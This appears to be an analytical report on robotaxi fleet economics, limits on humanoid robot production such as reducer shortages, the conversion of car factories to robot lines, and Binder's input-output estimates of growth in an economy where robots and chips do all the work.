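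Much of the computing power in Waymo's system comes from two chips that Waymo designed itself, which perform more than 1,000 trillion calculations a second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). Pony.ai instead uses four Nvidia Orin chips, which perform a similar number, 1,016 trillion, according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025).

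A custom chip can suit the job better, but a small fleet spreads the design cost over few cars. If the design cost $100 million, it would add $25,000 per car in a fleet of 4,000, more than the kit itself costs, and $5,000 per car in a fleet of 20,000. Pony.ai avoids this expense by buying a chip that Nvidia also sells to other carmakers.

A car that covers 172 miles a day at 15 miles an hour drives for 11.5 hours, so its computer is not used for driving during the other 12.5. A shared pool of chips running at 70% utilisation could in theory do the same work with about a third fewer chips. By the estimate above, that would save $700 to $2,100 per car, less than 2% of the price of an Ojai. The real saving would be smaller, because many people want taxis at the same time of day.

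Idle robotaxi chips hardly affect the world's supply of computing power either. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, so the custom chips for 4,000 Ojais would have the computing power of roughly 2,000 H100s. The Amazon data centre in New Carlisle has that of 818,000 H100s.

### What limits the fleets

Waymo had about 2,500 vehicles in early 2026, according to Electrek, and about 4,000 by August. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. The whole fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026), so California accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

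Among the Chinese companies, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July. Baidu's service covered 30 cities by October. Pony.ai's finance chief said in S&P Global Mobility's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis* that each car completed an average of 15 orders a day, about six fewer than the estimate for Waymo in California.

Vehicle supply looks like Waymo's tightest limit this winter. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* gives an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. Waymo added about 1,500 cars between early 2026 and August. To meet the target, it had to add 4,000 more in the roughly ten weeks from late October. At 18 rides per car per day, 8,000 cars would carry a million passengers a week, Waymo's public target for the end of the year. Missing the fleet target would therefore probably mean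 missing the passenger target too.

Politics could make the cars harder to get. Ojai bodies are made in Ningbo, China, and the US government is tightening its rules on Chinese software in connected vehicles. A senator has publicly questioned the use of Chinese-made bodies.

Money seems to be a fairly small obstacle to buying more cars. Another 16,000 Ojais would cost $2 billion at Morgan Stanley's price. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter, mostly for AI.

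Borrowing is expensive, though. *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate on Waymo's loan is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. On a new $125,000 car, that margin alone costs $6,600 a year, or 10 cents a mile, which is as much as the energy costs.

Pony.ai has less cash, about $1.15 billion, and wants other companies to buy many of its cars. In this arrangement, Pony.ai supplies the vehicles, a ride-hailing company finds the passengers and a local operator looks after the fleet. Pony.ai earns licence fees or a share of the revenue. 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026) describes more than 4,000 such cars as commitments from Uber and other partners, but Pony.ai says in its own filing that agreements for them are still under negotiation.

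Regulators can approve a robotaxi service well before it starts. In August a California regulator let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The area in Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18, but the company says it will introduce the service gradually. Hubbard suggests that some of the extra empty miles may come from cars preparing for new territory. If so, mapping and testing may take up part of the fleet before Waymo earns anything there.

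Safety problems have also interrupted growth. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July. It also paused service in five cities after a software update failed to stop cars from driving into standing water. Adding vehicles would not have solved either problem. Waymo's safety record in California is still improving. It had 6.0 collisions per million miles there in the third quarter, the lowest rate in seven quarters of comparable data.

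Demand may also become a limit. Waymo's California mileage rose 18% in the third quarter while its rides fell 3%. The freeway pause probably explains some of this, and September was a record month. But Hubbard also lists the possibility that the fleet grew faster than demand for rides.

### From taxis to humanoids

The most encouraging robotaxi result for humanoids is that a mature robot can need very little supervision. Waymo's cars need remote help about once every 204 miles, or once every 14 hours at 15 miles an hour. If a humanoid needed two minutes of help every 14 hours, supervision would add about 37 cents to its hourly cost, even if supervisors were busy only a fifth of the time. With one supervisor for every ten robots, supervision would add $3.05 an hour.

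Waymo needed years of work on a single task to reach that rate, and its cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. Roads differ between cities, but the task of driving stays much the same, whereas a humanoid that folds towels well may still be unable to load a dishwasher. A taxi in trouble can also stop and wait for advice, while a humanoid that stops its motors may fall over.

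The fall in the price of the vehicle is the part of the robotaxi experience that applies least to humanoid robots. Waymo cut the price of its base car from $75,000 to $38,000 by switching to another manufacturer in an industry that already makes tens of millions of cars a year. Humanoid makers, which together shipped about 22,500 robots in the first half of 2026, have no such industry to buy from and must build up the supply of actuators themselves.

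Cheaper cameras, lidars and chips can help both industries, but a full robotaxi kit would be poor value for a humanoid. At $20,000, it would add 73% to the price of a $27,300 G1. A robot walking around a warehouse also doesn't need to recognise objects 500 metres away in the dark, as an Ojai can, so much cheaper sensors should be enough.

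## Building ten million humanoid robots a year

Humanoid makers cannot buy their actuators from an older industry, so the supply of parts could limit how many robots they can build. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an April study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly output could grow if robots learned to do most manual work and demand became nearly unlimited. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers would run the expansion without help from the robots.

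### Where production stands

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, the world would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because it is much easier to double output from a few hundred robots than from half a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, since companies already use them for inspection and security.

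Humanoid production has kept up the pace so far in 2026. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). That is almost a fourfold rise in a year, or a doubling about every six months.

Other counts range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. The highest covers China alone and comes from the head of a Chinese industry body, quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid. Li (2026) warns in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that Chinese production is running ahead of proven demand.

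### What a surge in demand could do

Denain and Rivière looked at how much faster factories expanded when a war suddenly raised demand for their products. The last column shows the growth after the shock divided by the growth before it.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
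| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They conclude that a shock multiplies yearly growth by roughly 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the rubber and drone cases at either end. They then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. By then, they assume, humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. Three years of faster growth would give:

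> low: 200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ = 8.6 million a year
>
> high: 200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ = 33 million a year

Denain and Rivière give the range as 10 to 30 million. The high end looks doubtful because it needs 5.5-fold growth every year for three years, faster than any case in the table. However, robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would attract far more money than artillery shells, though wartime governments can order whole industries to change what they make, as the United States did with its car factories.

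### Factories and workers

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière therefore estimate that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build if funding were unlimited. They expect a new factory elsewhere to take two years or more, though an American car plant could switch to making robots in six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars.

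For the amount of factory space, they start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where Agility makes Digit. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume that it could really make 60% of the target:

> 6,000 / 70,000 = 0.09 robots per square foot per year

Car factories are similar, at about 0.1 cars per square foot. Building ten million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, which Denain and Rivière compare to 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that it would take 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

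The estimate for running the factories may be much too low, because it is based on battery and car plants. Agility plans to have 500 people at RoboFab, so each would make 12 robots a year if the factory made 6,000. At that rate, ten million robots would take more than 800,000 workers. Paying them the warehouse worker's $30.50 an hour would add about $5,100 to the cost of each robot, compared with about $700 of labour in a Unitree G1. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but they would have to make about seven times as many robots per worker to reach even the top of the estimated range.

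### The parts that would run short

Denain and Rivière also compared the world's current output of each component with the number that a humanoid needs. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. Even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras. The scarcer parts are in the joints:

| Part | Humanoids a year that today's supply could equip | Growth needed for ten million |
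|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 2.7-fold |
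| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.2-fold |

The first two rows set the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025:

> planetary reducers: 3 million a year / 6 per robot = 500,000 robots
>
> cycloidal reducers: 2 million a year / 4 per robot = 500,000 robots

The real ceiling is lower, because the calculation assumes that robot makers get every reducer in the world, and other industries need them too. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach 500,000 a year after five doublings, around the start of 2028.

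Better hands would make the shortage worse. The calculation above is for a fairly simple robot with 22 reducers, while Tesla's Optimus has dozens of actuators in its hands. If other makers copied this design, Denain and Rivière think the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. With 50 extra strain wave reducers in each robot, today's output of 12 million a year would supply only about 190,000 robots. The reducers in fingers are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing suppliers may not be able to make them.

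Simpler joints would have the opposite effect. A humanoid with low-ratio reducers like those in Unitree's G1 may largely avoid the ceiling. But if cooling breaks halve its working time, a buyer needs twice as many robots, and twice as many of every other part, to do the same work.

### Output by the end of 2030

Reducer makers can expand much more easily than chip makers. Their parts need accuracy to within micrometres, compared with nanometres for chips, and the makers don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are also investing heavily and accepting lower profits. Without a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière expect global reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. With a surge, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

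They combine the limits on factories and reducers to estimate the rate of production at the end of 2030, three years after the surge:

| Humanoids a year | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

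These figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of production at full speed. To support ten million robots a year, production of planetary and cycloidal reducers would have to grow 20-fold. Over three years, that means growing 2.7-fold a year, about as fast as American fighter production grew during the war. If most of the growth had to happen in the last two years, production would have to grow 4.5-fold a year, the same rate as for American tanks. Ten million robots a year is therefore possible, but would require something like a war effort.

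### GPUs for ten million robots

The robots also need chips to run their models. The following is a rough calculation with round prices, not a forecast. Suppose that each body costs $25,000, each GPU costs $50,000 installed, and seven robots share a GPU, as in the DreamZero test:

> GPUs: 10 million / 7 = 1.43 million
>
> cost of bodies: 10 million × $25,000 = $250 billion
>
> cost of GPUs: 1.43 million × $50,000 = $71 billion

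A year's production of robots would need almost as many GB300s as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which was about 1.5 million. The total of $321 billion is about a third of what companies will spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

The result depends heavily on the two assumptions about sharing and the price of a body:

| Price of a body | Robots per GPU | Bodies | GPUs | Bodies' share of the total |
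|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 25 | $250 billion | $20 billion | 93% |
| $25,000 | 7 | $250 billion | $71 billion | 78% |
| $25,000 | 1 | $250 billion | $500 billion | 33% |
| $10,000 | 7 | $100 billion | $71 billion | 58% |
| $10,000 | 1 | $100 billion | $500 billion | 17% |

Robot bodies and GPUs cost the same in total when the number of robots per GPU equals the price of a GPU divided by the price of a body. That is two robots per GPU for a $25,000 body and five for a $10,000 body. A more expensive GPU would raise both numbers. At the higher server price from earlier, $625,000 for eight B300s, the 1.43 million GPUs would cost $112 billion, excluding buildings.

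A $10,000 body is a reasonable guess for production on this scale. Todd assumes that the cost of a robot falls 20% each time production doubles, as the cost of solar panels did. In other industries the drop ranges from 5% to 40%. The production cost of Unitree's four-legged robots fell by about 17% per doubling of sales, close to Todd's assumption. Going from 16,000 robots a year to ten million takes a little over nine doublings. Over that many doublings, a 9% drop each time would be enough to bring a $25,000 body down to $10,000, and a 20% drop would bring it to about $3,100. During a surge, though, a shortage of reducers could keep prices high for years.

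Todd thinks prices could eventually fall even lower. A humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, so it might one day cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement remain hard to make. At $2,000, the bodies of ten million robots would cost $20 billion, much less than their GPUs.

By 2030 the world should have plenty of chips for this many robots. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total doubles every year, which is slower than it has been growing, they will sell about 320 million in 2030. A GB300 has the computing power of roughly 2.5 H100s, so ten million robots would need about 1% of that year's new chips if seven robots shared each GPU, and about 8% if each robot had its own. Robot makers would still have to pay as much for those chips as AI companies do.

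The GPUs would also need electricity and buildings. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.43 million GPUs would draw 2 gigawatts, about twice the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site. That site took longer to build than Denain and Rivière allow for building a robot factory in China.

The share spent on GPUs falls after the first few years because GPUs outlast robots. If robots last three years, making ten million a year eventually supports a fleet of 30 million, which needs 4.3 million GPUs. If the GPUs last five years, replacing about 860,000 of them a year costs $43 billion, while spending on bodies stays at $250 billion a year.

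Elon Musk is more worried about chips. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, he said that without Terafab, the company's planned chip factory, Tesla won't have enough AI chips to expand Optimus production (Tesla, 2026). But Tesla puts its chips inside the robot, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that a million onboard chips would need very few wafers. Musk's worry makes more sense for memory, or for tens of millions of robots. His warning also helps Tesla justify an expensive factory to its investors.

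### Converting the world's car factories

Ten million humanoids would replace only a small part of the world's manual labour. Todd expects demand to reach about a billion robots a year if they can really do human jobs, and estimates that converted car factories could supply almost that many. He assumes that a factory can turn out half the weight of robots that it did of cars:

> weight of cars: 90 million a year × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg
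>
> robots: 135 billion kg × 50% / 80 kg = 840 million a year

He thinks this might take less than five years. If manufacturers couldn't use car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

Weight is probably the wrong measure, because much of a car's weight is in large, simple parts such as body panels, while a humanoid has dozens of precise joints in 80 kilograms. Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space give a much lower estimate. At 0.1 cars per square foot a year, the world's car factories have about 900 million square feet. At 0.09 robots per square foot, they could make about 80 million humanoids a year, which is still eight times the ten million in the chip calculation.

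A reader of Todd's essay objected that factories are rarely the bottleneck. A car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, and it stops when one of them fails to deliver. Humanoid robots also need precise parts and careful calibration, which the reader compared to those of surgical robots and chip-making equipment. The reader expected the move from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

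The comparison with surgical robots is too pessimistic, since Unitree already makes thousands of humanoids a year for about $9,000 each. But the point about parts is strong. To make 840 million of the humanoids in Denain and Rivière's calculation, suppliers would have to increase their output of planetary and cycloidal reducers about 1,700-fold. That would take about five years at the 4.5-fold yearly growth of American tank production, or seven and a half years at 2.7-fold.

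### Tesla's first production line

Tesla is already trying a small-scale version of what Todd describes. It stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in early May and converted their production line in Fremont, California, to make Optimus. By August the company was building several hundred robots a week, up from a few dozen in the spring, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). At 300 a week, Tesla alone would match Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole world in 2025.

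The conversion took no longer than Denain and Rivière allow for an American car plant, but reaching full output is taking much longer. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla has installed most of a line designed for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, but that Musk said in October it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* gives the latest target. Managers hope to make 1,000 a week by the end of 2026. Output would then have to double about every three months to reach 20,000 a week within a year.

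The delay comes mostly from parts. Musk says that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", whereas Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its first cars from existing suppliers. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and production can go only as fast as the slowest supplier, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). Making a million robots a year with the joints Denain and Rivière use in their calculation would take 6 million planetary reducers, twice what the world makes now. Tesla uses custom gears and makes many parts itself, so it has to build much of this capacity from scratch.

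*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's engineers are still changing the hands and worry about the reliability of the gears. Musk also wants to be sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. He expects to solve these problems and start deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. His earlier dates were far too optimistic. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 robots that year, and a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek.

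### Poor bodies or poor control?

Tesla's difficulties are relevant to a disagreement between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they discuss when AI systems and robots could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Cotra thinks this will probably happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

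Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He bases this partly on Starship, a company whose delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier. The simple boxes on wheels seemed to work well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Waymo has also needed years to expand after its cars could drive themselves.

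Denain and Rivière's faster estimates may be consistent with this. If humanoid output grew 2.7-fold a year and reached ten million a year at the end of 2030, manufacturers would have made about ten million robots in total by then. At the same growth rate, they would pass 100 million in the spring of 2033, a little over five years after the surge in demand. If output instead stayed at ten million a year, they would reach 100 million at the end of 2039, about 12 years after the surge, which is within Lee's range.

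That calculation counts every robot ever made, including those that have broken. Lee's main concern is repair, and durability makes a huge difference to how many robots are working at once:

> working fleet = robots made per year × working life in years

Ten million robots a year would support a fleet of 50 million if each robot lasted five years, but only about 830,000 if each wore out after a month, as Musk fears. Lee gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow fails. He thinks manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but progress on reliability is hard to forecast.

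Cotra puts more weight on control. Companies already make tens of thousands of humanoids, and she thinks poor "brains" are the main reason these robots are not very useful. If so, a better model could make existing robots much more useful almost at once, and the surge in demand could come suddenly.

Remote control gives some idea of who is right, because it puts a human brain in charge of a robot's body. G1s under remote control reportedly keep up with Digit at carrying totes, so their bodies seem good enough for that job, apart from the cooling breaks. Physical Intelligence's success with keys and peanut butter also supports Cotra, because its robots had only simple grippers. Tesla has trouble with both body and brain. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robots' hands break and that the robots can take days to learn basic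 tasks, despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data.

Lee also doubts that most employers will want humanoids. A cheaper machine bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a job if a person brings it the parts. The fixed arms and container unloaders already in commercial use fit this view. Makers of robot arms would have to meet any surge in demand for such machines, and they start from 570,000 a year, compared with 16,000 for humanoids. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the varied tasks that remain, as language models did with writing and coding.

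Lee's view would change if the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, rose rapidly while costs fell and repairs became easier. Shipments are rising fast enough, but few of the robots do useful work yet. Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robot control stopped improving over the next two or three years. The doubling of OpenAI's success rate on XDOF's tests this autumn suggests that it is still improving quickly.

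## An economy in which robots and chips do all the work

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines will be able to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast the economy could grow after that.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's series of posts, gives a doubling time of about a year for an economy that uses today's production methods and reinvests everything it makes. By comparison, an economy that grows 2.5% a year takes 28 years. An expanding economy has to spend far more on buildings, machinery and metal than on robots and chips, so their price has little effect on this result.

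### How fast machines can make machines

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other, such as how much steel carmakers buy and how much electricity steelworks buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the American table for 2017, which covers 398 industries, and adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

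These data determine the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. As a simple example, imagine an economy with no workers and 300 identical machines. Each machine can either make 10 tonnes of steel a year or build one new machine a year, and every new machine contains 5 tonnes of steel. If 200 machines build and 100 make steel, the steelworks produce exactly the 1,000 tonnes that the builders need. Suppose a tenth of all machines wear out each year:

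> new machines: 200 a year
>
> worn-out machines: 300 × 10% = 30 a year
>
> growth rate: (200 − 30) / 300 = 57% a year

If new machines start work immediately, the economy doubles in ln(2) / 0.57 = 1.2 years. It grows more slowly if the two sectors are out of balance. With 150 machines in each sector, the builders make only 150 new machines a year, the steelworks have twice the capacity needed, and growth falls to 40%.

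The calculation for 398 industries has the same form:

> x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *Ax* is the output that other industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The solution gives the highest possible *g* and the mix of industries that achieves it.

If each machine in the example needs a robot to run it, and a robot takes a twentieth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine does, growth falls from 57% to 53% a year and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 1.3 years. If a robot takes ten times that much steel and machine time, the doubling time rises to 2.0 years, which is less than twice as long because most of the steel and machine time still goes into building machines.

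Binder's results for the real economy are remarkably similar:

| How factories run | Labour is free | Robots and chips at expected prices | Both ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of every week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

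Running factories around the clock would speed up growth more than getting the robots and chips for nothing.

### The body and its share of a data centre

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that its model runs in a data centre. A server with eight GPUs costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. Its computing speed is 30 PFLOP/s. For the computing power that replaces a human mind, Binder uses 1 PFLOP/s, the central estimate from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

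A robot that works around the clock therefore needs a thirtieth of a server:

> data centre per robot: $425,000 / 30 = $14,200
>
> equal cost: $30,000 / $14,200 = 2.1 PFLOP/s

A robot's body costs about twice as much as its computing. The two would cost the same if the robot needed a little over 2 PFLOP/s. The body's share of the hourly cost is larger because the body wears out sooner than the server. If the body lasts three years and the server five, the body costs $1.14 an hour and the computing 32 cents, and the two would be equal at 3.5 PFLOP/s.

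The computing may cost more than this. The server in Binder's appendix has eight H100s. By the figure used earlier for robotaxi chips, each performs about 2 PFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 16 PFLOP/s for the server. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high, but only for models in which half the weights are zero. If the server performs 16 PFLOP/s, a robot's share of the data centre would cost about $26,600, nearly as much as its body. Amazon's New Carlisle site gives a similar result, since $48,000 per H100-equivalent is about $24,000 per PFLOP/s.

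At $30 an hour, a robot working all year does about $263,000 worth of work, so Binder calculates that the body pays for itself in six weeks. Including the $14,200 of computing, the payback takes about nine weeks. For the server alone, Binder gives a payback of about a week, but the stated inputs give nearly three:

> value of work: 30 workers at a time × 8,760 hours × $30 = $7.9 million a year
>
> payback: $425,000 / $7.9 million = 0.054 years, or 20 days

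The work would have to be worth $84 an hour for a payback of one week. The mistake does not affect the growth rates, for which Binder assumes that one server replaces 130 full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year. That implies a payback of about 17 days.

### If a mind needs more computing power

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One adds up the calculations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another takes a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method, which suggests that somewhere between 0.01 and 100 PFLOP/s is enough. That range spans four orders of magnitude, and it makes a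 huge difference to the cost of a robot:

| Computing per robot | Data centre per robot | Share of robot's total cost | Payback at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | $142 | 0.5% | 6 weeks |
| 0.1 PFLOP/s | $1,420 | 5% | 6 weeks |
| 1 PFLOP/s | $14,200 | 32% | 9 weeks |
| 10 PFLOP/s | $142,000 | 83% | 8 months |
| 100 PFLOP/s | $1.4 million | 98% | 5.5 years |

Robots are still an excellent investment over most of the range. At the top of the range, however, a server that lasts five years would wear out before the robot had paid for itself, so employing people would be cheaper.

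Binder's tenfold test covers only the fourth row. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages requires about 5 cents' worth of data centre at 1 PFLOP/s, plus about 10 cents' worth of robot if the work is physical. The tenfold test raises these to 50 cents and $1. At 100 PFLOP/s, the data centre alone would cost about $5, more than three times the test's combined $1.50 for data centre and robot. The economy would then take considerably longer than 2.1 years to double, and it might not be automated at all.

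In a discussion of the series, Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in the cost of computing could slow growth a lot, but expects falling inference costs to remove the problem fairly soon. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, a thousandfold reduction would take 2.7 years. At the roughly twofold yearly fall that Zhu measured, it would take over nine years.

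Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1 PFLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than a million PFLOP/s. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses an estimate by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, who considers even a million PFLOP/s too low. At Binder's prices, that much compute would require a $14 billion data centre for each robot. The reply treats the computing cost of brain-like AI as an open question.

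The 1 PFLOP/s figure has two other limitations. It covers only calculation, and Carlsmith warns that memory and the speed of moving data are often the tighter limits, as they are for AI agents today. It also assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create. Today's robots already use comparable computing power but have nothing like a person's abilities. A B300 performs roughly 5 PFLOP/s, so seven robots running DreamZero on a shared B300 get about 0.7 PFLOP/s each, while a robot with two GPUs to itself gets about 10.

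### Why construction and machinery dominate

In the fastest-growing version of the economy, making robots accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Heavy industry accounts for most of the rest:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
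| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | | 1.4% |
| Data centres | | 0.5% |

Robots take such a small share because each one does so much work. A robot running continuously works as many hours in a year as more than four full-time employees, so 10 cents' worth of robots can replace a dollar of yearly wages. American manufacturers own about $2 of buildings and equipment for each dollar of value they add in a year, according to figures in *The industrial explosion*. To double its output, a factory needs a second building and a second set of machines, which cost far more than the robots that run them.

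A rough calculation for the whole world gives the same impression. If half of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers do physical work, about 410 million robots could replace that half, at a cost of $12 trillion. Replacing office workers takes computing but no robots, so the computing has to cover all 3.6 billion workers, which would cost another $12 trillion at Binder's prices. The $24 trillion total is about half the value of the fixed assets in the United States alone, which Binder puts at roughly $50 trillion.

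The shares in the table are based on today's prices, which would change a great deal as machinery and labour became cheaper. They also don't account for scarcity. A reader of the series argued that chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year, because it is extremely complex and slow to expand, and more money might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital, and that an economy could allow for long waits by building a larger chip industry. But Binder acknowledged that the problem might not be visible in the tables because they combine chips with other products.

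The treatment of robots has the same weakness. The 2017 table has no robot industry, so Binder built one from 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. This mixture cannot capture a shortage of precision reducers, which could limit early robot production.

### Mines, delays and consumption

Binder also tests several other things that could slow growth. Each row of the table adds one to those above it:

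| Added to the calculation | Doubling time, factories run as now | Doubling time, factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery times | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption has by far the largest effect. Binder represents it with a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against having more later, but doubts that economists can predict this choice for such an unusual economy. Countries in an arms race might reinvest nearly everything, while people who wanted better houses and more personal services might reinvest much less.

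There would probably be enough demand for the extra goods through the first few doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because a half-finished factory holds materials that could have produced something elsewhere. If every investment takes the same time to start producing, then:

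> growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Without delays, an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 a year doubles in 0.87 years. A half-year delay lowers the rate to 0.59 and raises the doubling time to 1.2 years. The table uses delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures.

Oil is the main concern among raw materials. Companies have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of what is left. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper would become harder to mine, but aluminium could replace it in most electrical uses.

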